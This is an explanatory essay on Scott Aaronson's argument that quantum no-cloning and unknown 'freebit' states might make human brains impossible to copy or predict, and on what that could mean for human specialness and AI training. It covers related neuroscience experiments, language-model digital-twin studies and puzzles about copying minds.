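# Scott Aaronson's no-cloning argument for what makes humans special next to AI

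## Aaronson's question and the physics he draws on

Scott Aaronson's no-cloning argument concerns what might still set humans apart if AI comes to do nearly everything that people do. Anyone who has a computer program can copy it, rewind it, rerun it, and use the copy to predict what the original will do. Nobody can do this to a living brain today. Aaronson explores the possibility that the laws of physics make it permanently impossible, and considers what that would mean for the value of human beings and for the training of AI.

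Aaronson poses the question in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), the written version of a talk. Much AI safety research is about how to keep advanced AI from going disastrously wrong. Aaronson instead supposes that AI goes right and keeps improving until it does just about any mental task at least as well as people do. He then asks, "What are we still for?" This supposition has since become much less hypothetical. At the time, OpenAI's model GPT-4 still struggled with problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2025, Aaronson reported in *The QMA Singularity* that the later model GPT-5 had supplied a step in his own research that he would have called clever had it come from a student.

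His answer combines three claims, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others. The first is that an AI that has written a good poem can write a thousand others as good, so no single poem commits it to anything in the way that a person's work commits its author. Anyone can check this abundance by pressing a refresh button, and it would remain a fact even if brains turned out to be copyable. The second is a conjecture about physics, that nobody could ever copy a brain accurately enough to produce a second instance of the same person. Whether physics rules this out is an open question. The third is a proposal for AI safety, that developers train AIs to value intelligent beings that nobody can copy or back up. Aaronson says he is not sure that this helps.

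Aaronson is a theorist of quantum computing, the study of what computers could do by exploiting quantum mechanics. His curriculum vitae (2024) lists a chair at the University of Texas at Austin and a visiting position on OpenAI's alignment team from 2022 to 2024, during which he gave the talk. He had worked out the physics a decade earlier in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), a long essay for the centenary of the computing pioneer Alan Turing. The 2024 essay summarizes that work in a few paragraphs and adds the argument about abundance and the safety proposal.

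AI was already in the background in 2013, when Aaronson wrote partly in response to people who expect a "technological singularity", after which humans might upload their minds to computers and run many copies of themselves. He thought that most academics dismissed such people too easily. If the brain is a kind of computer, conventional science gives us reason to expect that its program can be copied onto other hardware, and anyone who thinks this is impossible needs to explain what in the physical world prevents it.

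### From free will to prediction

The 2013 essay is about free will, but Aaronson sets most of that subject aside near the start. He observes that the phrase combines the idea that your choices are free of outside constraint with the idea that you are the one who wills them. He leaves the willing out of science because a skeptic could always insist that the true decider was God or an impersonating demon, and no observation could prove the skeptic wrong. He gives the idea of freedom a physical meaning, which he calls *Knightian freedom*. A system has it if no outside observer can predict what the system will do, even probabilistically, without destroying the system.

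Instead of asking whether humans have free will, Aaronson asks how well any machine that obeys the laws of physics could predict a person's choices without killing that person. The machine only has to give accurate probabilities, as physicists do for the decay of a radioactive atom. It can use any technology that known physics permits, including tiny robots that scan the brain from inside, even if no one could build it in the next thousand years. Aaronson dismisses the objection that a person who hears a prediction can defy it, because the predictor could keep the forecast sealed in an envelope until after the person chooses.

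Aaronson connects prediction to copying because he sees no test that could distinguish a perfect predictor of you from a second copy of you. Both would respond to every situation exactly as you would. A machine that predicted all your choices would have to contain something so similar to you that calling it only a model would be arbitrary.

Aaronson follows Turing in replacing one question with another. In 1950 Turing found "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and asked instead whether a computer could pass for a human in a typed conversation. Aaronson says a good replacement captures enough of the original question that nobody could ignore the answer, and is precise enough that one can see what progress would look like. He does not claim that the two questions are the same. His own question also differs from Turing's in a way that matters for AI. His conjecture is about copying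 a specific person, and nothing in his physics rules out a program that passes for a human being without reproducing any particular one.

Many philosophers would reject the swap, because predicting a choice doesn't control it. A friend who knows you well can predict that you will refuse a bribe, and you refuse it no less freely for that. Aaronson finds it hard to see why anyone would still credit a system with free will once an outsider could predict it completely, in practice and not just in principle. But he does not insist on this, and settles for the weaker claim that unpredictability has *something* to do with free will, much as intelligence has something to do with consciousness. The argument about AI needs even less, because whether anyone could copy a brain is a question of fact, whatever its bearing on free will.

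Aaronson claims only that his picture of the world is sensible, or at least not obviously crazier than the alternatives, and that it is falsifiable. It would be wrong if outsiders could predict human brains as well as they can predict a digital computer with a random-number generator attached. When a reader of his blog teased him about settling such matters "once and for all", Aaronson replied that he had only wanted to get what he had to say out of his system. The abstract of the version that Cambridge University Press published in 2016 still describes him as skeptical of his own perspective.

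### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

In quantum mechanics the full physical description of a system is its *quantum state*, from which the probability of every measurement result follows. The simplest case is the *qubit*, a system with two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can also be in a combination of the two,

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩,

where a and b are numbers called amplitudes, whose squared magnitudes add up to 1. Someone who measures the qubit to see whether it is 0 or 1 gets 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². The measurement also changes the qubit, which ends up in whichever basic state the observer saw. The amplitudes can take a continuous range of values, but the observer comes away with a single bit, and the rest of the information is gone.

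This already suggests that copying will be difficult, since one cannot look at the original closely enough to reproduce it. The *no-cloning theorem* makes the point exact: no physical process can make a perfect copy of an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Aaronson gives the proof in its simplest form. Imagine a copying machine that takes in the unknown qubit along with a blank one in the state |0⟩. It would have to turn the pair into two qubits that are each in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Multiplied out, the result it must deliver is

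a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩.

The trouble lies in the squares and products. Quantum evolution is linear, which means that what a process does to |0⟩ and to |1⟩ fixes what it does to every combination of them. A working copier must turn a |0⟩ into |00⟩ and a |1⟩ into |11⟩. Linearity then leaves it no choice about the combination, for which it must produce

a|00⟩ + b|11⟩.

The two expressions describe the same state only when a or b is zero, that is, when the qubit behaves like an ordinary bit. If the qubit's amplitudes were equal, two true copies measured separately would disagree half the time, whereas the machine's two qubits would always agree.

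The no-cloning theorem rules out perfect copies of unknown quantum states. A physicist who knows how a state was prepared can repeat the preparation to make another, but can't work out from a single specimen how it was prepared. The limits on copying a state and on learning what it is are really the same, because anyone who could copy an unknown state could make thousands of copies, measure them in different ways, and learn the amplitudes as accurately as they liked. Quantum mechanics does allow imperfect copies of unknown states, so anyone applying the theorem to brains has to say how good a copy would need to be. The theorem doesn't restrict the copying of ordinary data, which is why the weights of a neural network can be stored on a thousand servers at once.

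Cryptographers have found uses for this. In quantum key distribution, two people send each other a secret key encoded in qubits, and an eavesdropper who measures the qubits leaves detectable traces. Aaronson has worked on quantum copy-protection, which is closer to the present subject. Its goal is a physical object that responds to the outside world in an interesting way but hides the information anyone would need to predict its later responses. Researchers have shown that such objects are possible in at least a few special cases. Physics therefore allows an object to behave usefully while hiding its workings, though this doesn't show that brains are such objects.

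Aaronson thinks the no-cloning theorem may be needed to rule out copying a brain. Brains are wet, warm and enormously complicated, and he recalls a commenter in an online discussion who compared invoking the theorem to hiring the world's most high-powered lawyer over a parking ticket. But people can always answer that some future technology will overcome a practical obstacle, so only an obstacle that comes from the laws of physics would hold however far technology advances. Aaronson looked for one in classical physics, for instance in the impossibility of measuring a particle's position to infinite precision, and found nothing that would clearly work.

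The theorem also changes an old puzzle about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans you on Earth, radios the data to Mars and builds an exact duplicate there. What should happen to the person still on Earth? *Quantum teleportation*, a procedure that the physicist Charles Bennett and colleagues published in 1993, moves a quantum state from place to place with the help of an ordinary radio message. The sender and receiver begin by sharing two entangled qubits, which have a joint quantum state although neither has a complete state of its own. The sender measures the qubit she wants to transmit together with her half of the pair. This gives her two ordinary bits, which contain no information about the amplitudes, and she radios them to the receiver. He uses them to choose which of four simple operations to perform on his half, and the operation puts his qubit in exactly the state that hers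 was in. Her measurement has already destroyed the state at her end, as it must, because otherwise teleportation would be a way of cloning. The question about the person left on Earth therefore doesn't arise. If being you depended on quantum details like these, you might in principle be able to travel to Mars by radio, but no machine could duplicate you.

### Uncertainty that has no odds

Aaronson thinks the usual argument connecting quantum mechanics with free will is mistaken. It holds that quantum randomness leaves room for choice because measurement results are not fixed in advance. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive nucleus will decay, but physicists can calculate the exact probability that it will decay in any given hour, and with many nuclei they can predict almost perfectly what fraction will be left. It would be perverse to call the nucleus free because its decay is random.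 Aaronson also imagines an intelligent robot that takes its random numbers from decaying nuclei. If an engineer replaced the nuclei with a program that imitates them and changed nothing else, hardly anyone would say that the robot had lost its free will. If that is right, the nuclei were not the source of any free will it had.

An old argument goes further and concludes that free will makes no sense at all. If earlier events determine a choice, it is not free, and if they do not, it is random and so not free either. Aaronson agrees that neither a determined nor a random choice is free, but he argues that an event can be undetermined without being random in the technical sense. Randomness in that sense requires a known or knowable process that generates the event with definite probabilities. He compares asking whether the last digit of the Dow Jones stock average will be even three weeks from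 today with asking whether humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilization within 500 years. We know neither answer, but almost any reasonable person will put the chance of an even digit at one half, while no such agreement is in sight about the chance of contact.

Economists call the second sort *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. Programmers deal with the distinction all the time. A bug that strikes only when the random-number generator returns 3456 will rarely bother anyone, but one that strikes only when the user types 3456 could be serious, because that may be the one input the user cares about. A person with Knightian uncertainty might give a range of probabilities, saying for example that a homeowner will default on a mortgage with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and decline to narrow it further.

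If a predictor knows a system's quantum state, quantum mechanics gives the probability of every later result, and the only uncertainty left is ordinary randomness, like that of the nucleus. The no-cloning theorem matters when the state is unknown. If nobody can learn the state without destroying it, a predictor may lack even the probabilities. Aaronson is interested in unknown states that trace back to the beginning of the universe, and he calls qubits in such states *freebits*.

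Some thinkers deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Aaronson calls them Bayesian fundamentalists, after Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. They think a person who declines to give a probability just hasn't finished the analysis, and that a bookmaker could find the number by offering bets and seeing which ones the person takes. The classic theorems behind this view assume that a rational person will always accept at least one side of a bet. That assumption is open to doubt, because someone whose range for the mortgage runs from 0.1 to 0.3 might well refuse both sides of a bet priced at 0.2.

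Aaronson's main reply is that Bayes' rule determines how people should revise their initial probabilities, or *priors*, but not what those priors should be. Two people who start with different priors can both apply the rule correctly and still disagree. To get objective probabilities for everything, one has to assume that all rational beings share a prior. Some economists do assume this, because they think your prior should not depend on who you happened to be born as. Aaronson answers that people who accept this reasoning must still agree on which beings they might have been born as, and nothing forces them to. Others propose a specific prior that favors universes with short computer descriptions. Aaronson grants that a predictor who used it would converge on the right probabilities about as fast as possible, but he says that learning the probabilities is different from already knowing them.

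The reply is strong for extraterrestrials and weaker for a lone qubit. If one knows nothing about a qubit's state, symmetry suggests treating all possible states alike, which gives even odds for any measurement with two outcomes. A Bayesian can fairly call this a probability like any other. But if the qubit came from a slightly biased source, the even odds would be wrong, and the predictor couldn't detect this from a single qubit. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a best guess under ignorance counts as prediction. Aaronson's standard for prediction is the quantum theory of the hydrogen atom, which gives precise probabilities for nearly everything one could ask about the atom. He also concedes that no current physical theory requires Knightian uncertainty in the way that quantum mechanics requires probability.

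## How unknown quantum states could make a person unpredictable

Aaronson looks for such uncertainty in the universe's initial state. Physical laws describe how one state of the world leads to the next, but physicists have no accepted theory of the exact quantum state at the Big Bang, or even of the probabilities of the possible states. He suggests that a few qubits, called freebits, may have reached us from that time with their states still unknown. He calls this the freebit picture, and it is the only account he can think of that fits current physics and would make a brain impossible to copy.

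A qubit is a freebit only if no predictor, even one of unlimited intelligence, could work out its state by measuring anything in the universe, including the qubit itself. It isn't enough that nobody happens to know the state.

An ordinary bit could never meet this standard. Even if a single 0 or 1 had survived from the Big Bang inside someone's brain, and its value could not be inferred from anything else in the universe, the predictor could read the bit without changing it. The no-cloning theorem rules this out for a qubit in an unknown state.

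### From the early universe to the brain

Aaronson uses a hypothetical example to show how easily a candidate source of freebits can fail. Physicists detect a beam of photons whose polarizations look random. (Polarization is the direction in which light vibrates, and in a single photon it behaves as a qubit.) They notice a slight bias toward the vertical, which drifts over time in a way they can't explain, so freebits might be involved. Then they discover that the beam comes from a laser in another room and that most of the drift is due to changes in the laser.

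Even if freebits had caused the changes in the laser, the photons would still not be freebits. The laser is a large object, so a predictor could have examined its condition beforehand without disturbing it and learned the probabilities for the photons. Aaronson calls a fact like the laser's condition a *past macroscopic determinant*. A qubit can be a freebit only if there is no such determinant between it and the early universe.

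This definition needs a line between facts one can measure harmlessly, such as the position of a rock, and facts one can't, such as the polarization of an undisturbed photon. Cases range continuously between the two, and he admits he doesn't know where the line falls. He tentatively suggests that a fact counts as large-scale once information about it is escaping into space at the speed of light, so that nobody could ever gather it again.

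Near the Earth, the cosmic background radiation, the faint light left over from the hot early universe, is a better candidate source of qualifying qubits than sunlight. Most of the photons that reach us come from the Sun, but physicists understand the Sun well, and it would itself be a past macroscopic determinant. Many of the background photons have probably traveled undisturbed since they set out. They also interact readily with matter, and they caused a few percent of the static on old television sets.

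The photons of the cosmic background radiation set out about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so someone would have to explain how a quantum state survived until then, and why the hot early universe doesn't count as a past macroscopic determinant of the photons it released. The radiation also doesn't reach deep mines, so a miner would apparently lose her freedom when she went down and regain it when she came up. Aaronson accepts both objections and concludes that the background radiation could be at most part of the explanation. He would need a census of all the causal chains that could connect the early universe to us, which he says is beyond him. If the census showed that every qubit today traces back to a past macroscopic determinant, the freebit picture would be false.

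The physicist Victor Stenger argued that the early universe was far too hot to contain any interesting structure, so its initial state must have been essentially random. This would undercut the picture, because our uncertainty about that state might then be the ordinary kind, with known probabilities. Aaronson replies that a completely random state would have had the greatest possible entropy, or disorder, whereas according to the second law of thermodynamics, entropy was lowest at the beginning. Stenger answered that entropy started at its maximum for so small a universe, and that the maximum has risen as the universe expanded. The physicists Sean Carroll and Roger Penrose object that this would violate the reversibility of quantum mechanics. They think the early universe was highly ordered in its gravity, which no one yet knows how to describe in quantum terms.

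This reply defeats Stenger's argument but gives no positive reason to believe in freebits. An ordered beginning could even count against them. If physicists found a simple description of the initial quantum state, a predictor could start from it, and the only Knightian uncertainty left would be about where in the universe we are.

Tying a choice made today to the state of the universe billions of years ago may still seem absurd. Aaronson borrows the philosopher Carl Hoefer's idea that, because the basic equations of physics work in both directions of time, we may say that today's choice fixes the freebit's earlier state, and not the other way round. He allows this backward causation only for microscopic facts that nobody could have recorded without disturbing them. The no-cloning theorem prevents a freebit from having a second, independent effect, so no event can prevent its own cause.

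### From an ion channel to a decision

A neuron fires when sodium ions flow into it through channels, tiny pores that open and close. In Aaronson's example, an electron in the brain absorbs a single photon, which slightly alters the paths of a few molecules near one channel. The channel opens, the neuron fires, other neurons fire in response, and the person eventually makes a different decision.

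Neuroscientists model the opening and closing of channels as a random process, but they don't know where the randomness comes from. The philosopher Mark Balaguer asked several of them whether it was quantum in origin. Christof Koch answered that nobody knew how much of it came from quantum fluctuations and how much from the ordinary jostling of molecules. Sebastian Seung thought it was more a question for physicists. Haim Sompolinsky, a neuroscientist who doubts that these fluctuations matter to thought, concluded in a detailed review that scientists cannot yet rule out quantum indeterminism in some choices. Even if quantum events influence the channels, they would add only ordinary randomness unless some of them involve freebits.

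To see what a freebit would add, suppose that a woman is deciding whether to take a job in another city, and that one freebit in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ acts on a critical channel. If the outcome is 0, she has a 0.2 chance of accepting the job. If it is 1, her chance is 0.7. The overall probability that she accepts is

0.2 × (1 − |b|²) + 0.7 × |b|² = 0.2 + 0.5|b|².

A predictor who knew that |b|² was one half would forecast a probability of 0.45. But if nobody can learn anything about |b|², it could be any number from 0 to 1, so the probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7.

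Forecasters check their calibration by seeing whether events they gave a 45 percent chance happen about 45 percent of the time. In a hundred choices like this one, each with its own freebit, people might accept 20 of the jobs or 70, and the forecaster couldn't use those results to correct her next hundred forecasts. She might do well by luck, but no method would make her reliable. She would still know that a forecast of 95 percent was wrong.

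Each choice needs a fresh freebit because amplification uses the freebit up by turning its state into a large-scale fact that anyone can record. The woman's brain makes the decision, not the freebit. Aaronson says he wouldn't call freebits the essence of a person any more than he would the fatty coating that speeds signals along nerves.

Amplifying tiny disturbances isn't enough to make brains special, since many other systems, such as the weather, do it too. Aaronson imagines a supercomputer that has measured the whole atmosphere as precisely as quantum mechanics allows and predicts a 23 percent chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain date next year. An extra butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23 percent, because the computer has averaged over a vast number of possible histories.

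Aaronson thinks brains may differ from the weather because, in the simplest model, a neuron fires only if its incoming signals add up to more than a threshold. Most molecular changes would not affect the overall pattern of firing, but a few would push a critical neuron over the threshold and change the pattern drastically. One microscopic change might then shift the probability itself. The effects can also last, since one very bad decision can change the rest of a person's life, whereas a butterfly doesn't change how often thunderstorms occur.

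This is an argument from plausibility, and the size of the shift matters. A brain has an enormous number of noisy channels, which together might drown out the effect of any one of them, just as the other butterflies drown out the extra one. If the freebit in the job example could move the probability only from 0.449 to 0.451, a forecaster could ignore it.

The amplification also has to be fast. Aaronson says that a delay of ten seconds between the quantum event and the neural firing would presumably be fine, but a year would not. The event must also leave no other large-scale trace, because a predictor could measure that trace without disturbing the brain. He compares freebits with supersymmetry, a theory whose defenders can always say that its undiscovered particles are just beyond the reach of the latest experiment. A believer in freebits could likewise keep proposing longer delays, but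 freebits would explain less as the delay grew.

### Whether the brain has a digital layer

Even if most of this is right, brains might still be easy to copy if they have what Aaronson calls a clean *digital abstraction layer*. A computer has one, so engineers can copy everything in its memory without knowing what each electron is doing. In a brain, the layer might consist of the neurons and the strengths of the synapses between them. It would have to contain everything relevant to memory and thought and work like an ordinary digital computation, and microscopic events could affect it only as random noise with fixed probabilities. Someone could then copy the layer as data, replace the noise with a random-number generator, and lose nothing that mattered. Without such a layer, a copying machine would either miss something important or have to measure quantum states, which would disturb them.

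Neuroscientists have tested part of this by adding a few spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send, and observing the effects. London and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, inferred from the living cortex's sensitivity to added spikes that its activity must be very noisy. They concluded that the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code, which carries information in how often neurons fire rather than in the exact timing of each spike.

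Researchers can now record hundreds of neurons at once. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used patterned laser light to trigger spikes in single neurons in the visual cortex of six awake mice. They stimulated 54 neurons, usually adding between one and seven spikes, while recording from roughly 100 to 300 neighbors each time. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 percent of the neighbors were firing more and fewer than 1 percent were firing less. A neuron of this type connects directly to only 5 to 8 percent of its near neighbors, so part of the effect must have passed through other cells.

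That is easily fast enough for Aaronson's argument, but the experiment tests only the middle of his proposed causal chain. It began with whole spikes produced by a laser, so it can't show whether a single photon or channel could start the process. The response was brief, and the mice were resting, with no decision to make. *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* (Knauer and Stüttgen, 2019) reviews other experiments, which found that electrically activating one cortical neuron can measurably affect movement and perception.

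Some of what looks like noise in the brain may have ordinary causes that experimenters failed to control. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice as they touched things with their whiskers, and found that the response to a touch often varied as little as is theoretically possible. A simulated network of neurons can also tolerate a good deal of noise. In *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* (2015), adding a little noise to the model network noticeably shifted the timing of the spikes but made almost no difference to the accuracy of the result. Thirty times as much noise made the result only modestly less accurate.

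Sensitivity to small disturbances is therefore not enough to show that Aaronson is right. His argument needs the brain to amplify them, which the mouse experiments support, but if the cortex encodes information in firing rates, it may average out most of the amplified disturbances. Spike recordings also can't show where a disturbance came from. Spikes set off by a freebit could look just like spikes set off by heat, so someone would have to trace the cause back beyond the brain to tell them apart.

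Another approach is to ask where the brain stores memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of them memory specialists. Of those who answered, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than molecular details. When asked what they would need besides a complete static snapshot of a brain to read out a memory, only 5.2 percent of respondents chose quantum-level properties, while 46.5 percent chose recordings of changing activity. They disagreed on how detailed the snapshot would have to be, but most thought it could leave out the atomic details of molecules.

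The survey also asked about an emulated brain whose behavior nobody could distinguish from the original's. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that someone could in theory make one from a well-preserved brain, and 62 percent if researchers had also recorded the brain's cells before death. The median estimate for the first human emulation was around 2125. These are opinions from the few who responded, 12.1 percent of the memory specialists contacted and 7.3 percent of the others.

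There is direct evidence that long-term memory doesn't depend on continuous brain activity. In some operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* (2024) notes that this has no major effect on their long-term memories or personalities. This is a serious argument for a digital layer, but it is about how memories are stored, and a freebit need not be part of any memory. Someone with a complete record of what a woman remembers and values might still be unable to give the odds on a close decision, if the freebit that tips it reaches her brain only that morning.

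Researchers could eventually run a better test by emulating one animal and checking whether the emulation gives accurate probabilities for that animal's later choices. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention a model of a fruit fly's whole brain, which other researchers built from electron-microscope images of preserved slices. The model partly reproduced the fly's natural feeding behavior, but feeding is instinctive, so this doesn't show that anyone could copy what a particular fly had learned.

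### How well language models predict particular people

Researchers have also tried to predict individuals without examining their brains. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which they have since revised using newer models, Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them surveys. A language model then had to answer as each person would. Given both the interview and the survey responses, it matched 72.8 percent of the person's answers to a separate set of questions about social attitudes. Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3 percent. When the participants were asked again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5 percent of their own answers. The model's score was therefore about two-thirds of the way from the score for choosing the most common answer to the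 participants' own consistency. In economic games played for real money, though, the model predicted people no better with the interviews and surveys than with basic demographic facts.

Predictions on unfamiliar questions have been much weaker. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a certain article. Each "digital twin" was a language model given the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' averaged only 0.20, about as strong as that between height and intelligence. The twins' average accuracy (0.748) was about the same as that of models given only demographic facts (0.746), although the extra information did help somewhat in telling people apart. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi,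 Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had older models, including GPT-4, use a person's Facebook posts to fill in a personality questionnaire, but the posts did not consistently help.

These failures aren't evidence for freebits. The twins in the study by Peng and colleagues worked from about 128,000 characters of text per person, or roughly a million bits. Aaronson mentions 100 trillion bits, about one per synapse, as an estimate of the information needed to describe a brain, and suspects that even this is too low. A model given a hundred-millionth of that can fail for reasons unrelated to physics. The answers that people changed after two weeks don't show Knightian freedom either, since their moods or circumstances may have changed in ways that a good enough predictor might have foreseen.

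The successes don't refute him either. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a framework for research on AI copies of personalities, points out that matching recorded answers is a narrow test. It doesn't show whether a close friend could tell the copy from the person, or whether the match would last for years. Aaronson grants that people are often predictable. He imagines a machine that correctly predicts what most people will order for dinner and which socks they will put on, but regularly fails to predict their most important decisions. He suspects it would only slightly shake most people's belief in their own freedom. If the machine could also give well-calibrated probabilities for the important decisions, the freebit picture would be false.

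## Why being impossible to copy might make humans special

One of Aaronson's reasons for thinking humans special doesn't depend on quantum physics, so it would hold even if a machine could forecast our most important decisions. It also doesn't require humans to be better than AI at anything, and if humans are to stay special, it will have to be for something other than ability. In 2024 he predicted that AI would within years match the best human performance in any contest with objective rules and enough examples to learn from. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that AIs now outperform most humans at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge.

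Aaronson starts from what people value in creative work and asks whether an AI could be as good at music as the Beatles. He imagines an AI that has learned from all their records and produces 5,000 new songs in the style of "Yesterday" and "Hey Jude". He expects most people to say that the AI had matched only the band's technical execution, which was never the core of their genius. The harder test is whether it would have written "A Day in the Life" before anyone had written anything like it.

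Even if an AI matched the Beatles' achievement, listeners might not recognize it. By about 1967 the Beatles had aims that no musician had quite had before, and they succeeded partly by changing what their audience wanted. This kind of genius needs a public willing to follow one artist in one direction. People now judge music by standards the Beatles influenced, as they judge plays by standards Shakespeare influenced. Luck helped in both cases, and a different history might have left us with different standards.

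The public has little reason to follow an AI's artistic lead. When Aaronson used AI to write poems and make pictures, he hardly ever wanted to frame the results, because he could refresh and get others just as good. He saw little point in sending them to friends, who could generate their own, unless he wanted to show off a clever prompt. Likewise, if an AI proposed a new direction for music, anyone could rerun it and get a thousand others it could just as easily have proposed. If a person then chose one of these and promoted it, we might say the person had made the artistic decision. A human author, by contrast, can't write every book that anyone might request, even after writing a hundred.

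Aaronson admits that this is unfair to AIs. An AI could influence us as the Beatles did if everyone agreed not to look at the 10,000 other things it could have done, but he expects people to look. His argument therefore depends partly on a prediction about people's tastes and on how people use AI now. If a company trained a model, released one album and deleted the model, nobody could use it to generate alternatives.

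The argument also works better for art than for science. The physicist Mateus Araújo, commenting on the essay, accepted that people might value art because a unique human spent part of a lifetime on it. But he asked about everything else, including what Aaronson himself should do once AI can prove any theorem he can, faster and more elegantly. A proof is no less useful because a machine could supply another, so abundance matters less there than in art, where people care who made a work. Aaronson's own comparison supports this distinction, since he thinks someone else would have discovered relativity if Einstein had not, though perhaps without the thought experiments about trains and falling elevators.

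### The puzzles that copying creates

If brains could be copied like programs, people would lose this advantage too, and they would face some strange questions. Aaronson imagines a climber who makes a few backups of herself before a dangerous trip, then comes home safely and finds them an expensive nuisance. If she destroys them, is it murder, suicide or neither? A traveler who sends a copy of himself to Mars and leaves the original on Earth doesn't know where to expect to wake up. If the odds are even, could he make Mars more likely by having the machine there build a thousand copies?

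He turns this into a bet, using a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. You are under anesthetic when an experimenter flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, she wakes you in a white room. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes each one in an identical white room. You wake up in a white room. How likely is it that the coin landed heads? Many people say one half, because the coin was fair. Others say heads is a thousand times as likely as tails, because a thousand of you would wake up after heads and only one after tails.

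Now suppose that after heads, only one of the thousand rooms is white and the other 999 are blue. You again wake up in a white room. Someone who starts with even odds has to apply Bayes' rule as follows:

P(heads | white) = (½ × 1/1000) / (½ × 1/1000 + ½ × 1) = 1/1001.

The color of the walls makes her almost certain that the coin landed tails. Someone who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for heads ends up at even odds, but only because he first assumed that the number of copies alone made heads nearly certain. Many people find both results absurd, and nobody can consistently answer one half in both versions.

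Copying also bears on Newcomb's paradox, in which a predictor offers you two closed boxes and lets you take either the first or both. The second always contains $1,000. The first contains $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone, and is otherwise empty. Taking both seems to gain you $1,000 whatever the first box contains, but the predictor has never been wrong, so everyone who took only the first box left with $1,000,000. Aaronson would take only the first box. He reasons that you could base your choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so a reliable predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of you. While deciding, you couldn't tell whether you were the original or the simulation. If you were the simulation, your choice would affect what the predictor puts in the first box through ordinary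 cause and effect.

Aaronson thinks that treating the mind as a program running on the brain leads straight to such questions about copying, though people sometimes hope it will avoid them. If a person wants to know what she will experience next, it does not help to tell her that she will expect whatever her code makes her expect. The only way out he sees is for perfect copying to be impossible. This is a reason to care whether it is impossible, but he grants that it is not evidence that it is, because the universe has never tended to conform to our philosophical prejudices.

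Even then, the puzzles would disappear only if imperfect copies didn't raise them too. A duplicate with your memories who woke up in a white room would face the same bet as you, even if it didn't match you in every quantum detail.

### Destroying the last copy

Some of these puzzles are moral, and Aaronson says a moral objection is possibly the most pressing one against his project. Suppose trillions of emulated brains are running on digital computers and, unlike biological brains, lack Knightian freedom. Would it be acceptable to delete one that was pleading for its life?

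In his 2013 essay, Aaronson proposes a moral rule that covers both humans and machines. He opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts, perspectives, adaptations or ideas, except possibly by their owner. The destruction is worse if the thing was more valuable, took longer to create or is harder to replace. Under this rule, murder and genocide are wrong, and so are hunting a species to extinction and burning the Library of Alexandria. Deleting the last copy of an emulated brain would be murder, and he thinks the law should treat it that way. Deleting one copy among many would be at worst like damaging property, because someone could restore it from the others.

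Aaronson thinks a great advantage of the rule is that nobody has to find out whether an emulated brain is conscious before applying it. But he says that deleting the last copy is wrong because it deprives the rest of society of a unique store of knowledge and experience, whereas most people think that a murder wrongs the victim first. The rule also doesn't cover pain. Someone could torment an emulated brain and then restore it to its earlier state, and the only irreplaceable loss would be the memory of the torment. A reader of his blog later compared this to raping someone and then erasing the victim's memory, which nobody would excuse.

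Another reader pointed out that a thousand copies in different places see different things and soon become distinct. By Aaronson's own rule, deleting a copy would lose almost nothing if its last backup was a minute old, but a decade of experience if the backup was ten years old. The comparison with property damage therefore holds only for copies that have had little separate experience.

The 2013 rule also protects some AIs, because it depends on how many copies exist. An AI that had learned from one family for twenty years, and existed on a single machine with no backup, would count as irreplaceable. It would lose most of this protection once somebody copied it. In the 2024 essay, Aaronson instead favors beings that *cannot* be cleanly copied or backed up, because their thinking is inseparable from noisy hardware that will decay. The family's AI would fail this standard because it could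 be copied, even if nobody had done so.

Aaronson's reason, given in 2024, is that beings that can't be copied get only one chance. For now, the family's AI also gets only one chance. The later standard makes more practical sense in an emergency, because someone who feared for the AI could back it up in advance, but nobody can back up a human.

### The gerbil and the violin

Being impossible to copy seems too easy to acquire to be what makes humans special. Someone could feed an ordinary AI program random bits from the movements of a gerbil. If nobody can copy or predict the gerbil, nobody can copy or predict the combination, yet it would be odd to think that adding the gerbil gave the program a new moral standing.

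Aaronson discussed a version of this in the comments on the 2024 essay, with a lava lamp in place of the gerbil. If someone disconnected the lamp, the AI would behave about as intelligently as before and would be easy to copy. He therefore values a "well-marbled" mixture of intelligence and physical uncopyability, in which nobody can separate the noise from the thinking. Another commenter objected that quantum events sometimes flip bits in computer chips too. Aaronson joked that this might give AIs an extremely tiny bit of free will. He then said that engineers can separate a chip's noise from its computation, while it is at least plausible that nobody can do this in a brain.

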